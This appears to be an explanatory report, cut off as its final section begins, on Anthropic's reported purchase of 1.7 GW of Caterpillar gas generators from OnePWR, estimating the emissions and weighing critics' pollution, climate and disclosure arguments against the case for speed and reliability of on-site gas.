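# Emissions and climate implications of Anthropic's 1.7 GW gas generator purchase

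## What Anthropic bought and what is still unknown

In late September 2026 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, agreed to pay $3.4 billion for gas-fired generators to power its data centers. The generators, made by Caterpillar, can together produce 1.7 gigawatts (GW), somewhat less than two large nuclear reactors. Anthropic took over the orders from OnePWR Solutions, a power supplier in San Antonio, Texas, that had placed them about two years earlier. The deal became public on 8 November, when the Financial Times (FT) reported it.

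Generators that burn natural gas emit carbon dioxide, some unburned methane, and pollutants that harm people living nearby. People disagree about how much of each the purchase will add, partly because neither company has published where the generators will be installed, how many hours they will run, or what pollution controls they will have. Most emissions estimates are therefore ranges calculated from stated assumptions.

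### How the orders changed hands

OnePWR builds power plants for customers, keeps ownership of them, and sells the customers the electricity under long contracts. In February, OnePWR Solutions (2026) announced that it had more than 400 megawatts (MW) of generating equipment in stock, where 1,000 MW is one gigawatt, and expected more than 800 MW over the following 24 months. A month later, Caterpillar (2026) announced a plan with OnePWR and Vero3, a carbon storage company, for gas plants that would run around the clock while Vero3 captured their carbon dioxide and stored it underground. The first site was to have 500 MW and launch in 2026.

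OnePWR didn't have the money to complete its generator purchase from Caterpillar. Anthropic at first planned only to buy power from OnePWR, according to *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports* (Stan, 2026), The Next Web's account of the FT's story. Instead, Anthropic took over the generator orders and the work of installing the machines. It did not buy OnePWR itself, and none of OnePWR's staff moved to Anthropic.

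OnePWR's predicament is common. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, explains why many developers of such plants get stuck. Lenders want a long contract with a solid customer, and customers want a credible schedule before they sign. The developer can't offer that schedule until it has paid deposits on the equipment, which requires early funding. A customer that can buy the equipment outright solves this problem. Anthropic, which wants its own power mostly for speed, also inherited OnePWR's place in the queue. OnePWR had ordered before a recent rise in prices, according to ServerNews' *Anthropic потратит $3,4 млрд на газовые генераторы для ЦОД мощностью 1,7 ГВт* (2026), a Russian trade report.

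The sale first became public in late September, when the investment bank Piper Sandler published a short notice that it had advised OnePWR on the $3.4 billion sale of its power generation platform to a "frontier AI lab", one of the few companies that build the most advanced models. Hardly anyone noticed. Hong (2026), in *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers*, connected the notice with the FT's story on 10 November. Hong also reported that the generators should become available over the next two years, which means by about the end of 2028.

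### How much of this is documented

Piper Sandler worked on the sale, so its notice is first-hand evidence of the sale, the seller and the price. OnePWR's and Caterpillar's announcements are first-hand evidence that OnePWR held a large stock of generating equipment and had dealings with Caterpillar. None of these documents mentions Anthropic.

The FT is the source for the buyer's name, the 1.7 GW figure and the account of the abandoned plan to buy power. For the deal's size, it cited one person who knew about the deal. Both companies declined to comment to the FT, and neither responded immediately to Bloomberg or to Fortune, which published Hong's article. The bank's notice and the FT's report give the same price, so they very likely describe the same deal. The matching price is weaker evidence of who the buyer was, since the FT may have started from the notice. Still, there are few possible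 buyers, and neither company had denied the story by 10 November.

Anthropic's own filings give context for the reported purchase but do not confirm it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s SEC Filing Cites Power Limits as FT Reports $3.4 Billion Deal* (2026) discussed the FT's report alongside a 2 November filing in which Anthropic warned that access to power can limit its expansion. The filing amended its S-1, the registration statement that a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. In a passage that Hong quoted, Anthropic wrote that it expected "increased competition among users for the same natural gas supply" where on-site generation is feasible, but a company could expect this without owning any generators.

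In February, OnePWR counted a little over 1.2 GW of generators in stock or on the way, but seven months later it sold Anthropic 1.7 GW. OnePWR's count stopped at February 2028, and the most likely explanation for the difference is that deliveries to Anthropic run some months past that. OnePWR may also have ordered more generators before the sale. If the sale included the equipment already in stock, Anthropic could have several hundred megawatts to install well before the last machines arrive.

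The $3.4 billion price probably does not cover finished power plants, with all their transformers, switchgear and batteries. It works out to $2 billion per gigawatt of generators. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a complete plant for an off-grid data center costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. Such a plant needs more generating capacity than the computers alone require, but even with 50% more, it would cost about $3.3 billion per gigawatt of generators.

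### Power, energy and running hours

A gigawatt is a measure of power, the rate at which a machine can deliver electricity at a given moment. Energy is power multiplied by time: one gigawatt running for an hour produces one gigawatt-hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so the most that Anthropic's generators could produce in a year is

1.7 GW × 8,760 hours = 14,892 gigawatt-hours, or about 14.9 terawatt-hours (TWh).

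An average American home uses roughly 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year. At that rate 14.9 TWh would supply about 1.4 million homes.

No fleet of generators runs at full output all year. Its capacity factor is the electricity it produces in a year as a share of what it would produce if it did. For these generators, the capacity factor depends mainly on what Anthropic uses them for.

The FT described generators for data centers, which suggests on-site generation. The industry also calls this behind-the-meter generation, because the electricity never passes through the utility's meter. An on-site plant can serve as the main supply, bridge power or backup. A main supply runs day and night, with or without a grid connection in reserve. Bridge power also runs day and night, but only for the few years until the utility delivers a connection, after which the plant becomes a reserve. Holbrook and colleagues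 call bridge power the most popular approach. A backup plant runs only when the grid fails, which may be just hours a year.

Even when generators are a site's main power supply, they don't all run at once, because some are always waiting for repair or standing by in case another fails. In an illustration by Holbrook and colleagues, a 1,000 MW data center has 1,200 MW of generators. Anthropic's rival OpenAI has a wider margin at an off-grid site it is opening in Shackelford County, Texas. The site has more than five hundred 4.25 MW engines, at least 2.1 GW in all, for 1.4 GW of computing equipment. With cooling added to the load, engines in that proportion would average perhaps 80% of full output when the computers are fully busy, and less while the site is filling up.

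| How the generators run | Capacity factor | Electricity in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Full output, every hour | 100% | 14.9 TWh |
| Main supply to a full data center | 80% | 11.9 TWh |
| Main supply to a data center still filling up | 60% | 8.9 TWh |
| Backup, 100 hours at full output | 1.1% | 0.17 TWh |

The capacity factors in the table are assumptions, and they make a seventyfold difference between main supply and backup. The history of the deal makes backup unlikely. OnePWR marketed its equipment for round-the-clock power under long contracts, and Anthropic first planned to buy that power, which a company doesn't usually do if it expects the machines to sit idle. Main supply is the better assumption, at least for the first years, though Anthropic has not confirmed this.

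According to ServerNews, Anthropic expects to have more than 3.5 GW of computing capacity in 2026 and to add as much again in 2027. The OnePWR generators are a large addition, but they could power only a minority of that 7 GW.

### Engines or turbines

Caterpillar sells two kinds of gas-fired generator, reciprocating engines and gas turbines. Reciprocating engines work much like truck engines, burning gas inside cylinders to drive pistons that turn a generator. Gas turbines burn gas in a stream of compressed air, and the hot exhaust spins a set of blades. Holbrook and colleagues place Caterpillar's G3520 engine in a class that runs from about 0.5 to 4.5 MW per unit, while industrial turbines produce tens of megawatts each. Anthropic has therefore bought either roughly 400 to 700 of the larger engines or fewer than a hundred turbines.

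Emissions depend on the type of generator. A generator's heat rate is the fuel energy it uses to produce one kilowatt-hour of electricity, so a lower heat rate means higher efficiency. A kilowatt-hour contains 3,412 British thermal units (Btu), so a machine with a heat rate of 8,500 Btu turns 40% of its fuel energy into electricity and loses the rest as heat. Engines of this class generally have lower heat rates than small turbines working alone, so they release less carbon dioxide for the same electricity. But they also release more unburned methane, known as methane slip, which can offset much of that advantage.

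Press reports don't establish which type of generator Anthropic bought. Stan and Hong both wrote of generators without naming a type. *Anthropic skips six-year waitlist with massive $3.4 billion gas turbine generator deal* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) mentions turbines in the headline but "gas-fired generators" in the text, which looks more like loose wording than separate information. Caterpillar's March announcement with OnePWR doesn't settle the question either, because the company listed both gas generation equipment and gas turbines among the things it could supply.

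Caterpillar's other sales to data centers are better evidence, and they suggest that 1.7 GW of "Caterpillar generators," without further detail, probably means engines rather than turbines. The trade magazine Modern Power Systems reported an order for 2 GW of G3516 gas engine generator sets for a campus called Monarch. Power Progress, another trade publication, reported that a data center project in Utah will use a fleet of G3520K engines. Holbrook and colleagues note that Caterpillar is also raising its output of large engines to nearly three times the 2024 level. The company sells its turbines mostly under a different name, Solar Turbines.

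OnePWR probably ordered reciprocating engines, but turbines are still plausible, and it may have ordered some of each. The current turbine shortage is only weak evidence for engines. According to Holbrook and colleagues, manufacturers' first free delivery slots are now past 2030, and data center developers have turned to engines instead. But OnePWR ordered around the autumn of 2024, and early in the rush turbines took most of the orders for on-site data center power.

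### What neither company has disclosed

As of 10 November the following was still missing from the public account:

- The sites. Stan reported that nobody outside the deal knows where the generators will go, or whether they will go to one place or several. There is a tempting match: Holbrook and colleagues wrote on 10 September that Anthropic's flagship campus in Texas would have more than 1.5 GW of off-grid generation. That is close to 1.7 GW, and OnePWR is a Texas company. But they named no supplier for the campus, and no report of the deal connects the two. Anthropic has other gas generation on order as well, including a deal for 300 to 500 MW with Enchanted Rock, a maker of small engine sets.
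- The exact models, and with them the heat rate and the methane slip.
- The running hours, and whether the data centers will have a grid connection, now or later.
- The pollution controls. The most important is selective catalytic reduction (SCR), an exhaust treatment that uses ammonia or urea and a catalyst to turn most of the nitrogen oxides (NOx), which irritate the lungs and help form smog, into nitrogen and water. Developers normally have to state such controls when they apply for an air permit, but without a site nobody knows which state's files to search.
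- The fate of the carbon capture plan. In March OnePWR intended to own and run 500 MW of gas power with capture attached. Neither company has said whether any of the machines that Anthropic took over were meant for that project, or whether Anthropic will take up the idea.

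## The case against the purchase

Criticism of the purchase began on 9 November, the day after the FT's report, so critics have had to argue without knowing where the generators will be installed or how clean their exhaust will be. Much of the criticism appeared in the week of Anthropic's initial public offering in mid-November.

The critics all object to Anthropic's reliance on gas, but they have different reasons and want different things. Of the main critics, only the advocacy group Climate Power devoted a whole statement to this purchase. The others cite it as an example or object to Anthropic's growth in general, and one wrote months before the deal.

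### Pollution near the generators

Climate Power's *Anthropic Is Now a Worse-Polluting Data Center Company Than Elon Musk* (2026) is mostly about air pollution, a separate problem from climate change. Nitrogen oxides and fine particles do much of their damage near the source, to people who may get nothing from the computing, whereas carbon dioxide spreads through the whole atmosphere and does the same harm wherever it is emitted. Climate Power cites a New York Times story that linked data center pollution to heart disease, asthma, lung cancer and strokes in nearby residents. Lori Lodes, the group's president, said families "deserve to know what these generators will put into their air" and what Anthropic will do to protect their health. She wants the company to spend its billions on clean power and on protecting the communities where it operates.

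Climate Power also claims that Anthropic now has a larger air pollution footprint than Elon Musk's SpaceX, which powers its data centers near Memphis, Tennessee, with gas turbines. The claim comes from the group's own tracker of data center pollution. Lodes said that Anthropic was one of the cleaner companies when the tracking began.

It isn't clear whether the OnePWR generators count toward this ranking. Climate Power presents the $3.4 billion investment as making Anthropic one of the worst polluters, but Lodes says the company already pollutes more than Musk's and is "getting even worse" with the purchase. Few of the generators can be running yet, since deliveries are due to continue until about the end of 2028, so the ranking must either include future emissions or be based on other data centers that Anthropic uses.

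One of those is in Memphis, where Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month. Climate Power also criticizes Anthropic for this arrangement. Anthropic has responded to criticism of the Memphis site, but not to criticism of the generators. *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street* (Raimonde and Maxwell, 2026), a Bloomberg article from August, reported that a spokesperson replied that Anthropic was engaging with residents and officials in the city, including the mayor.

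Climate Power also argues on political grounds that Americans dislike data centers that run on coal and gas far more than those that run mainly on clean energy, and that news of the deal came days after voters demanded limits on data centers in the midterm elections. Lodes accused Anthropic of "doubling down" despite those demands. But Anthropic agreed to the deal in September, more than a month before the vote.

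Opponents have already sued over on-site gas plants in San Antonio, OnePWR's home city. According to Environmental Integrity's *Environmental Groups Sue Illegal Data Center Power Plant Projects in San Antonio* (2026), three environmental groups filed a federal lawsuit on 21 September against the developers of two data center campuses with gas-fired power plants, arguing that the projects are illegal. Nobody has publicly linked Anthropic's generators to either campus, but if Anthropic installs them in Texas, it could face opponents who have recently sued over similar projects.

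### Public benefit and the meaning of safety

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' returns against its stated public benefit and the interests of people materially affected by its conduct. Lodes argues there is no public benefit in asking communities to accept polluted air "in exchange for more computing power." People who live beside a gas plant are among those its owner affects, so her point has some basis in the law. However, the law only requires directors to balance these interests, and Lodes doesn't weigh the harm against any good the computing might do.

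Yoder (2026) notes in the environmental magazine Grist that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over disagreements about ethics and safety. In her article, *Even the 'good guys' of AI are locking in fossil fuels*, she writes that the company has a lot to say about preventing AI from killing everybody but much less about its own contribution to climate change. In the subheading, Grist asks why that contribution doesn't "make the cut" when Anthropic claims to develop AI safely.

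The purchase raises serious doubts about how Anthropic describes itself. The company asks the public to trust it because it takes responsibility for harm its technology could do to people who never agreed to the risk. Greenhouse gases from its data centers also harm such people, and the damage lasts for centuries. On this view, a company that plans for speculative dangers from AI has little excuse for leaving the well-understood danger of its emissions out of those plans. The argument applies even if Anthropic is no worse than its rivals, as long as its emissions are large enough to matter.

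Yoder uses the OnePWR deal as evidence that they are. She calls it the largest known single purchase of its kind by an AI lab. OpenAI's site in Shackelford County has at least 2.1 GW of gas engines, but her description can still be right if a developer ordered those engines or if OpenAI bought them in several lots.

The headline's charge of "locking in" fossil fuels is about the future: once a company has paid for a generator, each further kilowatt-hour costs it only fuel and upkeep, so cleaner power has to be very cheap to displace the generator. Anthropic originally planned just to buy electricity from OnePWR under a contract that would have had an end date. Owning the generators gives it more reason to keep them running. But if they serve only as bridge power, the lock-in would be much weaker.

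Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, has a broader criticism of Anthropic's approach to safety. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she says that since its first safety policy the company has focused too much on possible catastrophes and too little on harm from existing AI. Her examples concern chatbots rather than power plants, but if she is right, the omission Yoder describes is part of a pattern.

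### Gas as an existing policy

Ketan Joshi, a climate writer who used to work in the wind industry, would not have been surprised by the purchase. His May 2026 article *Why Anthropic’s ultra-dirty deal shouldn’t surprise you at all* was about a different deal, Anthropic's agreement to use SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center in Memphis. He argued that Anthropic had never cared much about climate or air pollution, and that well-meaning people who had switched from ChatGPT to Claude on ethical grounds had misjudged the company.

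Joshi's main evidence is a policy paper from July 2025 in which Anthropic urged the US government to set targets for new gas generation. He acknowledges that the paper also favours more solar and nuclear power. The paper also recommended faster permits for geothermal, gas and nuclear plants. This is good evidence that Anthropic was willing to rely on gas more than a year before it bought the generators, but weaker evidence that the company doesn't care about climate, since it might care and still put speed first.

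Later events fit Joshi's account. Anthropic bought the generators four months after his essay. Then, on 27 October, Collins (2026) reported in *Anthropic says it will be burning lots of natural gas*, for the technology site TechRadar, that Anthropic had told prospective investors it would rely on natural gas. The FT revealed the OnePWR deal almost two weeks later. If gas is the company's general plan, critics have less reason to treat the purchase as a one-off response to a supplier's money troubles.

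### The size of the data centers

Joshi's deeper objection is to how big data centers have become. A small solar plant is going up next to Colossus 1, and he calculates that it will replace less than 2% of the gas burned there. According to a database he cites, running the site entirely on solar power without a grid connection would take between 7,649 and 10,199 acres of panels, compared with 88 acres so far. He argues that even clean projects have material impacts at this size, but says this is not an argument against solar power.

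The same reasoning applies to the OnePWR generators. Joshi puts Colossus 1's consumption at about 2.9 TWh a year. Anthropic's generators might produce 11.9 TWh a year, about four times as much, if they were the main supply to a full data center. If the land needed grows in proportion, replacing them with solar panels would take roughly 31,000 to 42,000 acres, or 50 to 65 square miles. Texas is sunnier than Memphis, so the panels would probably need less land there.

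Joshi also argues that data centers are taking equipment, including batteries, that could have helped grids use more wind and solar power. An estimate of a generator's exhaust emissions would not include this effect. Colossus 1 has 655 megawatt-hours of batteries, partly because its computers' demand for power changes faster than its gas plant can adjust.

Joshi does not think Memphis is exceptional, either. Of the 1,358 data center projects in the database, 184 have a larger greenhouse gas footprint than Colossus 1, and the top 58 account for half of all the emissions. Many of the projects are only plans, and Joshi notes that they may never go ahead. He wants the industry to give up its largest projects, whereas Climate Power asks Anthropic to power its data centers differently.

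Greenpeace USA also objects to the scale of Anthropic's plans. *In response to Anthropic's public stock offering* (Jackson, 2026), published on 16 November, quotes Charlie Cray, a senior strategist at the organisation. Cray said that Anthropic was asking average investors to join it in "throwing the planet into the climate furnace." He was objecting to the company's plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on very large data centers. The generators cost $3.4 billion, less than 2% of even $200 billion, so cancelling them would do little to satisfy him. Whether his accusation is right depends on how much Anthropic actually builds and how it powers the data centers that these generators don't supply.

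The Sierra Club (2026), an American environmental group, makes the argument about the industry as a whole. In a November report, it warned that data center projects are on track to reverse 15 years of emission cuts in three years. According to Newsroom America's *Sierra Club Warns Gas-Powered Data Centers Could Erase Years of Climate Progress* (2026), the warning assumes that developers build every data center they have proposed, which is unlikely. The group also counts more than 550 gas plants that utilities are planning. Anthropic's generators would probably be in addition to those, since a utility is unlikely to own them.

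The Sierra Club blames the companies, but it also puts much of the blame for the slow growth of clean energy on the Trump administration's efforts to stop new wind and solar farms. It calls on state regulators to keep energy affordable, require data centers to run on clean energy and make them accountable to the communities around them.

### Silence about emissions

Some critics object mainly to how little Anthropic has said about the climate consequences. Worland (2026) wrote in *The Climate Question Hanging Over Anthropic's IPO*, published in TIME on 20 November, that the company was relying on gas for its coming data centers without saying much about what this would mean for the climate. He starts from Anthropic's IPO filing rather than the OnePWR deal. The filing described a move toward the company's own dedicated data centers, after years of mostly leasing space from companies such as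 Amazon and Google. The IPO raised around $81 billion, the most in history, so many new shareholders now have a stake in how Anthropic powers those data centers.

Raimonde and Maxwell reported in August that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had disclosed its greenhouse gas emissions, published a sustainability report or pledged to reach net zero, which means cutting emissions and offsetting whatever remains. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta report their emissions and have net-zero goals, although their emissions are rising quickly. Anthropic had joined Frontier, a coalition that supports removing carbon dioxide from the air.

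Ioannis Ioannou of London Business School told Raimonde and Maxwell that AI companies "should absolutely be disclosing," given the possible scale of their impact. Sasha Luccioni, who assesses the climate impact of AI models at the Sustainable AI Group, told them that businesses wanting to choose AI with sustainability in mind are "flying blind." In June, UN secretary-general António Guterres had called on the industry to disclose all its energy, water and land use and to commit to renewable power.

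Anthropic replied that it is working with Watershed, a carbon accounting company, to measure its footprint and comply with a new California law. It has also hired a sustainability specialist from Salesforce. Joshi, however, writes that when journalists asked about energy use and emissions, Anthropic referred them to a blog post that he considers misleading about tech companies' climate footprint.

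The California law applies to companies with more than $1 billion in revenue that do business in the state. Its first reporting requirements, due to take effect in November, cover emissions from a company's own operations (Scope 1) and from the energy it buys (Scope 2). Raimonde and Maxwell point out that Anthropic might classify emissions from rented data centers as supply chain emissions (Scope 3), which companies won't have to report until 2027 at the earliest.

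The generators would be harder to leave out. If Anthropic owns and runs them, their greenhouse gases are Scope 1 emissions. In this one respect, the purchase could make the company more transparent than buying the same power from OnePWR would have. However, the first report will cover an earlier year, so it won't include them. And because the law covers only greenhouse gases, it won't give Lodes the figures she asked for on the pollutants neighbours will breathe.

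### The facts the case depends on

The critics' case rests on these factual claims, though no single critic needs all of them:

- The generators will run for most of the year, and for many years. As backup, or as a bridge for a short time, they would do much less harm.
- Less gas would burn without the purchase. This requires that no other buyer would have run the same generators just as much, and that Anthropic would have found cleaner power or used less of it.
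- Clean power was a realistic alternative. Climate Power's main demand assumes this. Joshi's doesn't, because he would have Anthropic and its rivals build smaller data centers.
- The generators will stand close enough to people, and emit enough after any pollution controls, to damage their health.
- Anthropic already has a larger air pollution footprint than SpaceX. Climate Power's headline depends on this, but its objection to the generators doesn't.
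- Anthropic's total emissions are, or will soon be, large enough that a company concerned with safety should count them among the harms it tries to prevent.
- Anthropic has published little about its emissions or how it will limit them. The complaint about silence needs only this claim, and would stand even if the generators turned out to be cleaner than the alternatives.

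## The case for on-site gas power

Anthropic declined to comment to the FT on the generators. The closest it has come to defending them is a passage on electricity and fuel in its S-1. Amazon, gas producers and investment analysts have argued more openly for gas, but only about other projects or gas in general.

### What Anthropic told investors

The passage is from the S-1's list of business risks. Companies write these lists partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they tend to mention anything that might go wrong. The passage is therefore good evidence of Anthropic's plans and worries, but it isn't an argument that gas is the right choice.

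Anthropic's main worry is running short of power. Heatmap News' *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Is Worried About Data Center Power, ESG Backlash* (2026) quotes the company as writing that delays in securing energy and water could slow "the pace at which newly commissioned compute becomes available for use." Anthropic also told investors that demand for electricity has grown faster than power plants and transmission lines, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Bears Fuel Costs for Planned Gas-Powered Data Centers* (2026).

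Some of the company's planned data centers will have their own gas plants. *How AI is powered* (2026), a critical study of Anthropic's contracts by the Better Data Center Project, estimates that on-site gas will supply about 2.5 GW, or 25% of Anthropic's contracted power.

At some of these sites Anthropic will pay for the fuel and related charges, which exposes it to changes in gas prices. The company did not connect these terms to OnePWR. But if it runs the OnePWR generators itself, it will presumably buy their gas too.

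As the main supply to a full data center, the generators would produce 11.9 TWh a year and burn about 101 trillion Btu of gas, at a heat rate of 8,500 Btu per kilowatt-hour. Each $1 rise in the gas price per million Btu would therefore cost Anthropic about $100 million a year. That is small compared with the $70.7 billion in computing and infrastructure commitments that, as Hong reported, fall due in the 12 months after September.

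Pipelines are a more serious risk, because a plant can't run without gas, whatever gas costs. Anthropic told investors that pipeline bottlenecks could affect its gas-powered sites. It also expects more competition for pipeline capacity, because data centers will cluster in the places where regulators allow on-site power.

### Getting power sooner

Speed is the main argument for on-site gas. A utility that agrees to supply a very large data center may first have to build transmission lines, substations and even power plants, which Anthropic told investors can take years. On-site generators need a gas supply and an air permit, but no new transmission lines. If the machines are available, the data center can open before the utility is ready.

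The Information reported that the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, could grow to as many as 20 buildings, but that the grid operator could supply power to only eight until new lines were built several years later.

Delay is expensive for an AI company. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month in rent in Memphis. If that covers all of Colossus 1, which draws about 330 MW on average, the same rate for a 1,360 MW data center would be about $5 billion a month. The OnePWR generators could power a site of that size at 80% of full output. Most of the rent pays for chips, which Anthropic could put off buying for a site without power, so a month's delay would cost it much less than $5 billion. But if a month's delay cost even $500 million, the generators would make up their $3.4 billion price by letting the site open about seven months sooner.

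Anthropic's way of building data centers makes it more useful to have power early. Under a strategy it calls Anthropic Direct, the company commits to buildings separately from chips. Buildings take longer to arrange but cost much less, so it can secure them early and choose the chips later. A generator order similarly lets it arrange power before choosing chips.

This explains why the purchase suits Anthropic, but it benefits the public only if Anthropic's rapid expansion does. Anthropic gave one reason to think so in *Covering electricity price increases*, where it wrote that the country needs new data centers quickly to stay competitive in AI and protect national security. A supporter could add a reason based on the company's legal purpose, which Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term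 benefit. If having a careful company at the front of the field makes AI safer, then letting it fall behind less careful rivals also does harm. Both reasons support building fast, but they justify gas only if no cleaner source of power would be ready in time.

Anthropic's S-1 offers some support for that condition. The company wrote that clean energy "may not be available in the quantities or on the timelines we require," or might cost more, but it gave no prices or dates.

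### Taking over an old order

On-site gas power is fast only if the buyer can get generators. Anthropic warned investors that generators, turbines, transformers and substations can take years to obtain. OnePWR's place in Caterpillar's queue let Anthropic avoid some of that wait.

It is hard to say how much time this saved. The Tom's Hardware headline puts the wait at six years, which may be right for turbines. But Anthropic probably bought engines, which developers can get sooner, so it probably saved less than six years.

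The earliest generators delivered are the most likely to supply power sooner than a grid connection would. Deliveries will continue until about the end of 2028, and Anthropic then has to install the last machines. Those would save little or no time at a site where the utility could provide a connection in three years.

### Amazon's defence of a larger plant

Amazon has publicly defended a similar decision. It plans to power a data center campus in West Texas with solar panels, batteries, and up to 7.65 GW of on-site gas generation, 4.5 times the capacity of Anthropic's purchase. Harder (2026) reported the company's reasons in the Axios article *At New York Climate Week, Amazon defends massive natural gas plant*.

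Amazon says connecting to the Texas grid takes too long, so the campus will start out independent of it, though it is designed to connect eventually. It also argues that by building its own supply, it will pay the full cost of powering the campus and won't raise electricity bills for Texans.

Kara Hurst, Amazon's chief sustainability officer, discussed the project in New York on 21 September, around the time Anthropic was agreeing to its own deal. She said that Amazon was still committed to its pledge to reach net-zero emissions by 2040 and would buy clean energy "where and whenever possible," but would continue to grow. Hurst admitted that the company doesn't yet know all the ways it will reach that target.

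Anthropic could make both parts of Amazon's argument, but Amazon has also named a region, announced solar panels and batteries to go with the gas, and set a net-zero date. Anthropic hasn't disclosed sites or any clean power to go with the OnePWR generators, and as of August it had no net-zero pledge. Amazon's argument therefore supports choosing gas for speed more than it supports Anthropic's handling of the consequences.

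### Other customers' electricity bills

A data center that makes all its own power does not raise other people's electricity bills in either of the two ways Anthropic describes in its pledge to cover such increases. A data center that draws from the grid may require new lines and substations, and utilities often spread the cost among all their customers. Its demand also tightens the electricity market, which pushes up prices.

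Critics reply that private power plants still raise costs for other customers. Varun Sivaram, who runs the startup EmeraldAI, said at the same Axios event that these plants compete with utilities for turbines and switchgear. "You suddenly raise the prices of all the inputs," he said. He also thinks that running a private utility is expensive for AI companies. He wants data centers to stay on the grid and use less power when it is under strain. His company has a commercial interest in this approach because it works on making data centers flexible. Asked about the effect on costs, Hurst said that the grid "needs a lot of work" and that Amazon was also investing in its reliability.

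Anthropic's generators would also draw on the same gas supply as homes and power plants, and gas prices affect what many households pay for heat and electricity. At 80% of full output, the generators would use about 0.27 billion cubic feet a day, roughly 0.25% of US production. That is too little to move national prices, although it could affect prices where pipelines are already full.

Across the industry, the research firm Cleanview counts 110 GW of on-site gas projects underway, up from 20 GW in summer 2025, according to Latitude Media's October newsletter *Cracks emerge in data centers' gas buildout*. Better Data Center Project counts 177 GW of planned capacity. If developers built 110 GW and ran it as heavily as Anthropic might run its generators, it would burn about 17 billion cubic feet of gas a day, around 15% of US production. Developers will probably cancel many of these projects,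 but if even half go ahead, their demand for gas could raise bills even for people who don't share power lines with a data center.

On-site power protects other customers from paying for new power lines, at least while the data center stays off the grid. The claim that it leaves their bills unchanged is plausible for one purchase but doubtful if the whole industry generates its own power this way.

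### Reliability

Data centers run day and night, so an on-site plant without a grid connection has to be more reliable than an ordinary power plant. Using many small generators helps because each failure removes only a little power.

Suppose a data center needs 1,360 MW from a 1,700 MW plant, and each machine in the plant is out of service 8% of the time, independently of the others. With 34 turbines of 50 MW each, the plant would fall short whenever seven or more were out at once, which would happen about 1.6% of the time, or six days a year. With 400 engines of 4.25 MW each, 81 would have to be out at once. On average only 32 would be out, so the chance of a shortfall is practically zero.

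Small engines also make it easier to follow changes in demand. Operators can start and stop them one at a time and keep the rest near full output, where they are most efficient.

The calculation's weak point is its assumption that machines fail independently. A pipeline failure would stop all 400 engines at once. AI computing can also strain a whole plant, because its demand for power can jump by megawatts within milliseconds. Batteries like those at Colossus 1 help smooth these swings.

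Several on-site plants have had equipment problems this year. Latitude Media collected reports of cracked turbines at small British projects and at SpaceX's Colossus campus in Memphis, and of trouble with backup turbines in Abilene. In Loudoun County, Virginia, a data center's on-site turbine plant failed over the summer, and the operator ran diesel generators for nearly 24 hours while neighbors complained about noise and air pollution. All of these cases involved turbines, so they are weaker evidence against Anthropic's purchase if it bought engines.

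Hundreds of engines also need a lot of skilled maintenance. Jon Parella, who runs the battery company TerraFlow Energy, told Latitude Media that sites need mechanics who can repair gas engines and service them every year. Sheldon Kimber, head of the Google-owned power developer Intersect, called the number of inexperienced teams entering the business "absolutely absurd." Anthropic has little experience running power plants, and none of OnePWR's staff joined it. ServerNews reported that OnePWR will help with engineering and construction. That would make installation easier, but Anthropic would still have to find people to run the plants for years afterwards.

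### Gas as a bridge

Supporters of on-site gas often present it as bridge power, needed only until a grid connection or cleaner electricity is available. Amazon's plan to eventually connect its campus to the grid is one example. Anthropic has not said that it regards the OnePWR generators as a bridge. The generators could also provide some of what Sivaram wants, since a data center with its own generators can stop drawing on the grid when other customers need the power.

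Because Anthropic owns the generators, it could use them as a short-term bridge. A company that buys power under a long contract may have to keep paying after it stops needing the electricity. Anthropic can switch its generators off, move them or sell them, and engines of a few megawatts are easier to move than a large power station. But it may not want to, because machines it has already paid for are cheap to keep running.

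Anthropic's other contracts suggest that it is planning for the long term. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that some of the company's power deals run for 20 years, about four times as long as its chip leases. These deals may not be for gas, and none is known to involve OnePWR. But given that Anthropic makes 20-year commitments elsewhere, we should not simply assume that its gas plants are temporary. A dated plan to connect each site to the grid would be much better evidence that they are.

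The gas industry hopes for long-term customers. Marcellus Drilling News' *AI Giant Anthropic Tells Wall Street It Needs Gas—and Pipelines* (2026), written for the gas business in Appalachia, welcomed the S-1 as news that should make drillers, pipeline companies and royalty owners "sit up and take notice." It appeared before the FT revealed the generator deal, so it was responding to Anthropic's general plans. The article stressed that Anthropic was more worried about pipeline capacity than gas supply, which is useful to anyone who wants to build pipelines.

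EQT, the largest US gas producer, has already agreed to supply a proposed off-grid AI data center at Homer City, Pennsylvania, that could have 4.4 GW of computing power. The Information expects gas to flow into new markets such as off-grid data centers for decades. Producers hope for that long-term demand, but it would contradict the argument that gas is only a temporary bridge.

Technology executives are less enthusiastic about gas than gas producers are. At CERAWeek, a large energy conference in Houston, Trump administration officials and gas executives promoted cheap American gas as an advantage in the AI race. The Information reported that the technology companies paying for the data centers also wanted renewables, batteries and nuclear power, partly because gas could be more expensive by the time new plants open.

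Some investment analysts side with the gas producers. *Pain at the Plug*, by the investment bank William Blair, rejects the common view that solar and wind power are cheap. It judges sources instead by energy return on investment, the energy a source delivers divided by the energy needed to build and run it. On this measure, the bank favors nuclear power and sources that can run on demand, such as gas and batteries. But the measure leaves out the damage from emissions, so Anthropic can't use it to judge whether gas is worth the harm to the climate.

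### Whether AI will cut emissions elsewhere

A broader defence is that AI will help other industries cut more emissions than data centers add. For example, better software can reduce waste in factories and buildings or help grids use more wind and solar power.

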